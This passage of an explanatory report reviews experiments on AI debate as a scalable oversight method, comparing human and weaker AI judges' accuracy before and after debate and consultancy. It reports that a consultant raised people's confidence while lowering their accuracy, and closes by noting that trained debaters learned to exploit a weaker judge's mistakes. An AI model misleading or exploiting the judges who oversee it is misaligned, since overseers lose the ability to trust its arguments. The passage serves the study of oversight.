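Two later studies used human judges who already had views. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after consultancy.

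Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, set out to study a gap in capability between debaters and judges instead of a source hidden from the judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of every debate. The judges were 507 people without expertise in the subjects and eight AI models that rank below Claude Opus 4.5 on standard benchmarks. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs, with ten pairs of statements on each. For one pair, judges had to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded exploratory research before losing interest.

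Before the debate, each judge chose one of two statements and rated their confidence, which measured what they already knew about the question under debate. The judge then read three rounds of argument and chose again. Carro and colleagues also asked people a more general question, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist, and kept the numbers of right and wrong answers to it roughly balanced.

The table gives accuracy before and after debate for people and for AI models without any instruction about what to believe.

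| Judge | Before | After | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Two other small open models also became less accurate. Consultancy did not help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. It significantly lowered the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4, from 84.4 to 76.6 per cent.

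The human result depends on 23 changes of mind among 92 people. After debate, 19 of the 54 who began with the wrong statement switched to the right one (35 per cent), and 4 of the 38 who began with the right one switched away (11 per cent). If people had been guessing again, the two rates would have been similar, as they were after consultancy (41 and 44 per cent). The difference between the rates after debate is good evidence that debate moved people towards the truth. The evidence that debate left them more accurate than consultancy did is weaker, because the final difference of 9 percentage points has a standard error of nearly 8.

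Carro and colleagues raised human accuracy further, from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, by grouping people who had read the same debate into threes and weighting their votes by confidence. Letting people discuss the debate brought no further gain. Among AI judges, panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent in panels of seven judges from five different models, but did not help panels whose judges were all the same model.

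Most of the AI models were far more accurate than people on these questions, both before and after the debate, although the title might suggest that people make better judges than weaker AI models. The models' training data probably included the facts, which left little for debate to correct. Carro and colleagues therefore instructed some models to hold a false general belief and others a true one. Debate then significantly improved GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers also told the models to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so these results may partly reflect how each model balanced the two instructions.

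Carro and colleagues list further caveats. The gap between the debater and the larger AI judges was narrow. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no subject expert checked them. The questions are difficult because their content is specialised, not because they take many steps of reasoning. The study also did not report how often the debater knew the right answer.

The study's human judges lacked facts more than skill. A person can't work out by thinking whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the instructions forbade looking it up. By the test used throughout this report, that is an informational gap, although the experiment hid no text. Carro and colleagues come close to this reading in suggesting that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The human judges also had no verified quotations, which may be one reason their accuracy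 was only 57.6 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for Khan and colleagues' judges, though the two studies differ in many other ways.

### Varying the gap in skill

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether debate helps a weak judge reward a stronger model's answers more accurately. The judge sees the problem and the proposed answer in every condition, so the experiment withholds no text. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of the results, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. On code and logic tasks where they had no such advantage, debate had no effect. A model can rank higher than the judge on general benchmarks and still lack this advantage on a particular problem.

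The same paper cites work by Engels and colleagues (2025) that used four games to measure how often a weaker system successfully oversees a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate of the four for a given difference in skill. In all four games, the rate fell as the stronger system improved.

A judge may also be too weak to use an argument between experts. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) kept the same two AI advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and changed the judge. In its alternative to debate, the advisers work through their disagreement step by step towards a consensus. This beat debate by 6.3 per cent on average for the weakest judges and lost to it by 3.7 and 2.8 per cent for the two stronger groups. The paper suggests that weak judges find a consensus easier to check than sophisticated opposing arguments. However, two advisers with the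 same blind spot can agree on a mistake. The result also comes from a single pair of advisers, since judge ability did not vary significantly with the second pair.

### From hidden stories to hard computations

Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60 to 88 per cent on questions about stories they could not see. An overseer can expect a similar gain when AI systems debate a difficult proof that she can see only if the debaters know the truth. Researchers guaranteed this for the stories by giving the debaters the text. With a proof, the honest debater may be unable to find the error, which is called the obfuscated arguments problem. When Khan and colleagues tried debate on GPQA, without an article, they had the impression that the debaters knew too little to argue persuasively for either answer.

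The dispute must also end in something the judge can settle. A quotation from a story qualifies because the software has verified it and any competent reader can understand it. The nearest equivalent in a proof is a single step that the judge can check. The theoretical protocols force the debaters to narrow their dispute to such a step. In these experiments, however, the debaters argued freely and the judge read the whole transcript, so the decisive point was not guaranteed to be one she could check.

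Even when a judge can check a point, she has to follow the argument that leads to it. In Khan and colleagues' main set-up, the judge was often the same model as the debaters and lacked only the story. When they used weaker models as judges, debate still helped, but it recovered a smaller share of the accuracy those judges would have had with the story. GPT-3.5-Turbo became markedly less accurate as a judge when debates went beyond two rounds. A gap in skill therefore reduced the benefit of debate even within this hidden-text experiment.

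Finally, the judge has to give the debate the right weight against her own opinion. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from about 85 per cent before Carro and colleagues' debates to 79 per cent afterwards, which could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72 to 48 per cent, which is too large a drop to be due to chance. A judge without the story starts near 50 per cent, so she can lose little accuracy in this way.

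Studies that tried both mostly found that debate helped when the judge lacked a text but not when the judge lacked the skill for a hard computation, so success in the first case does not predict success in the second. The theory of debate assumes debaters who play well, and most of these experiments used models not trained to debate, so the disappointing results do not refute it. Carro and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues that trained debaters on mathematical reasoning, with a weaker model as the judge. Accuracy rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.
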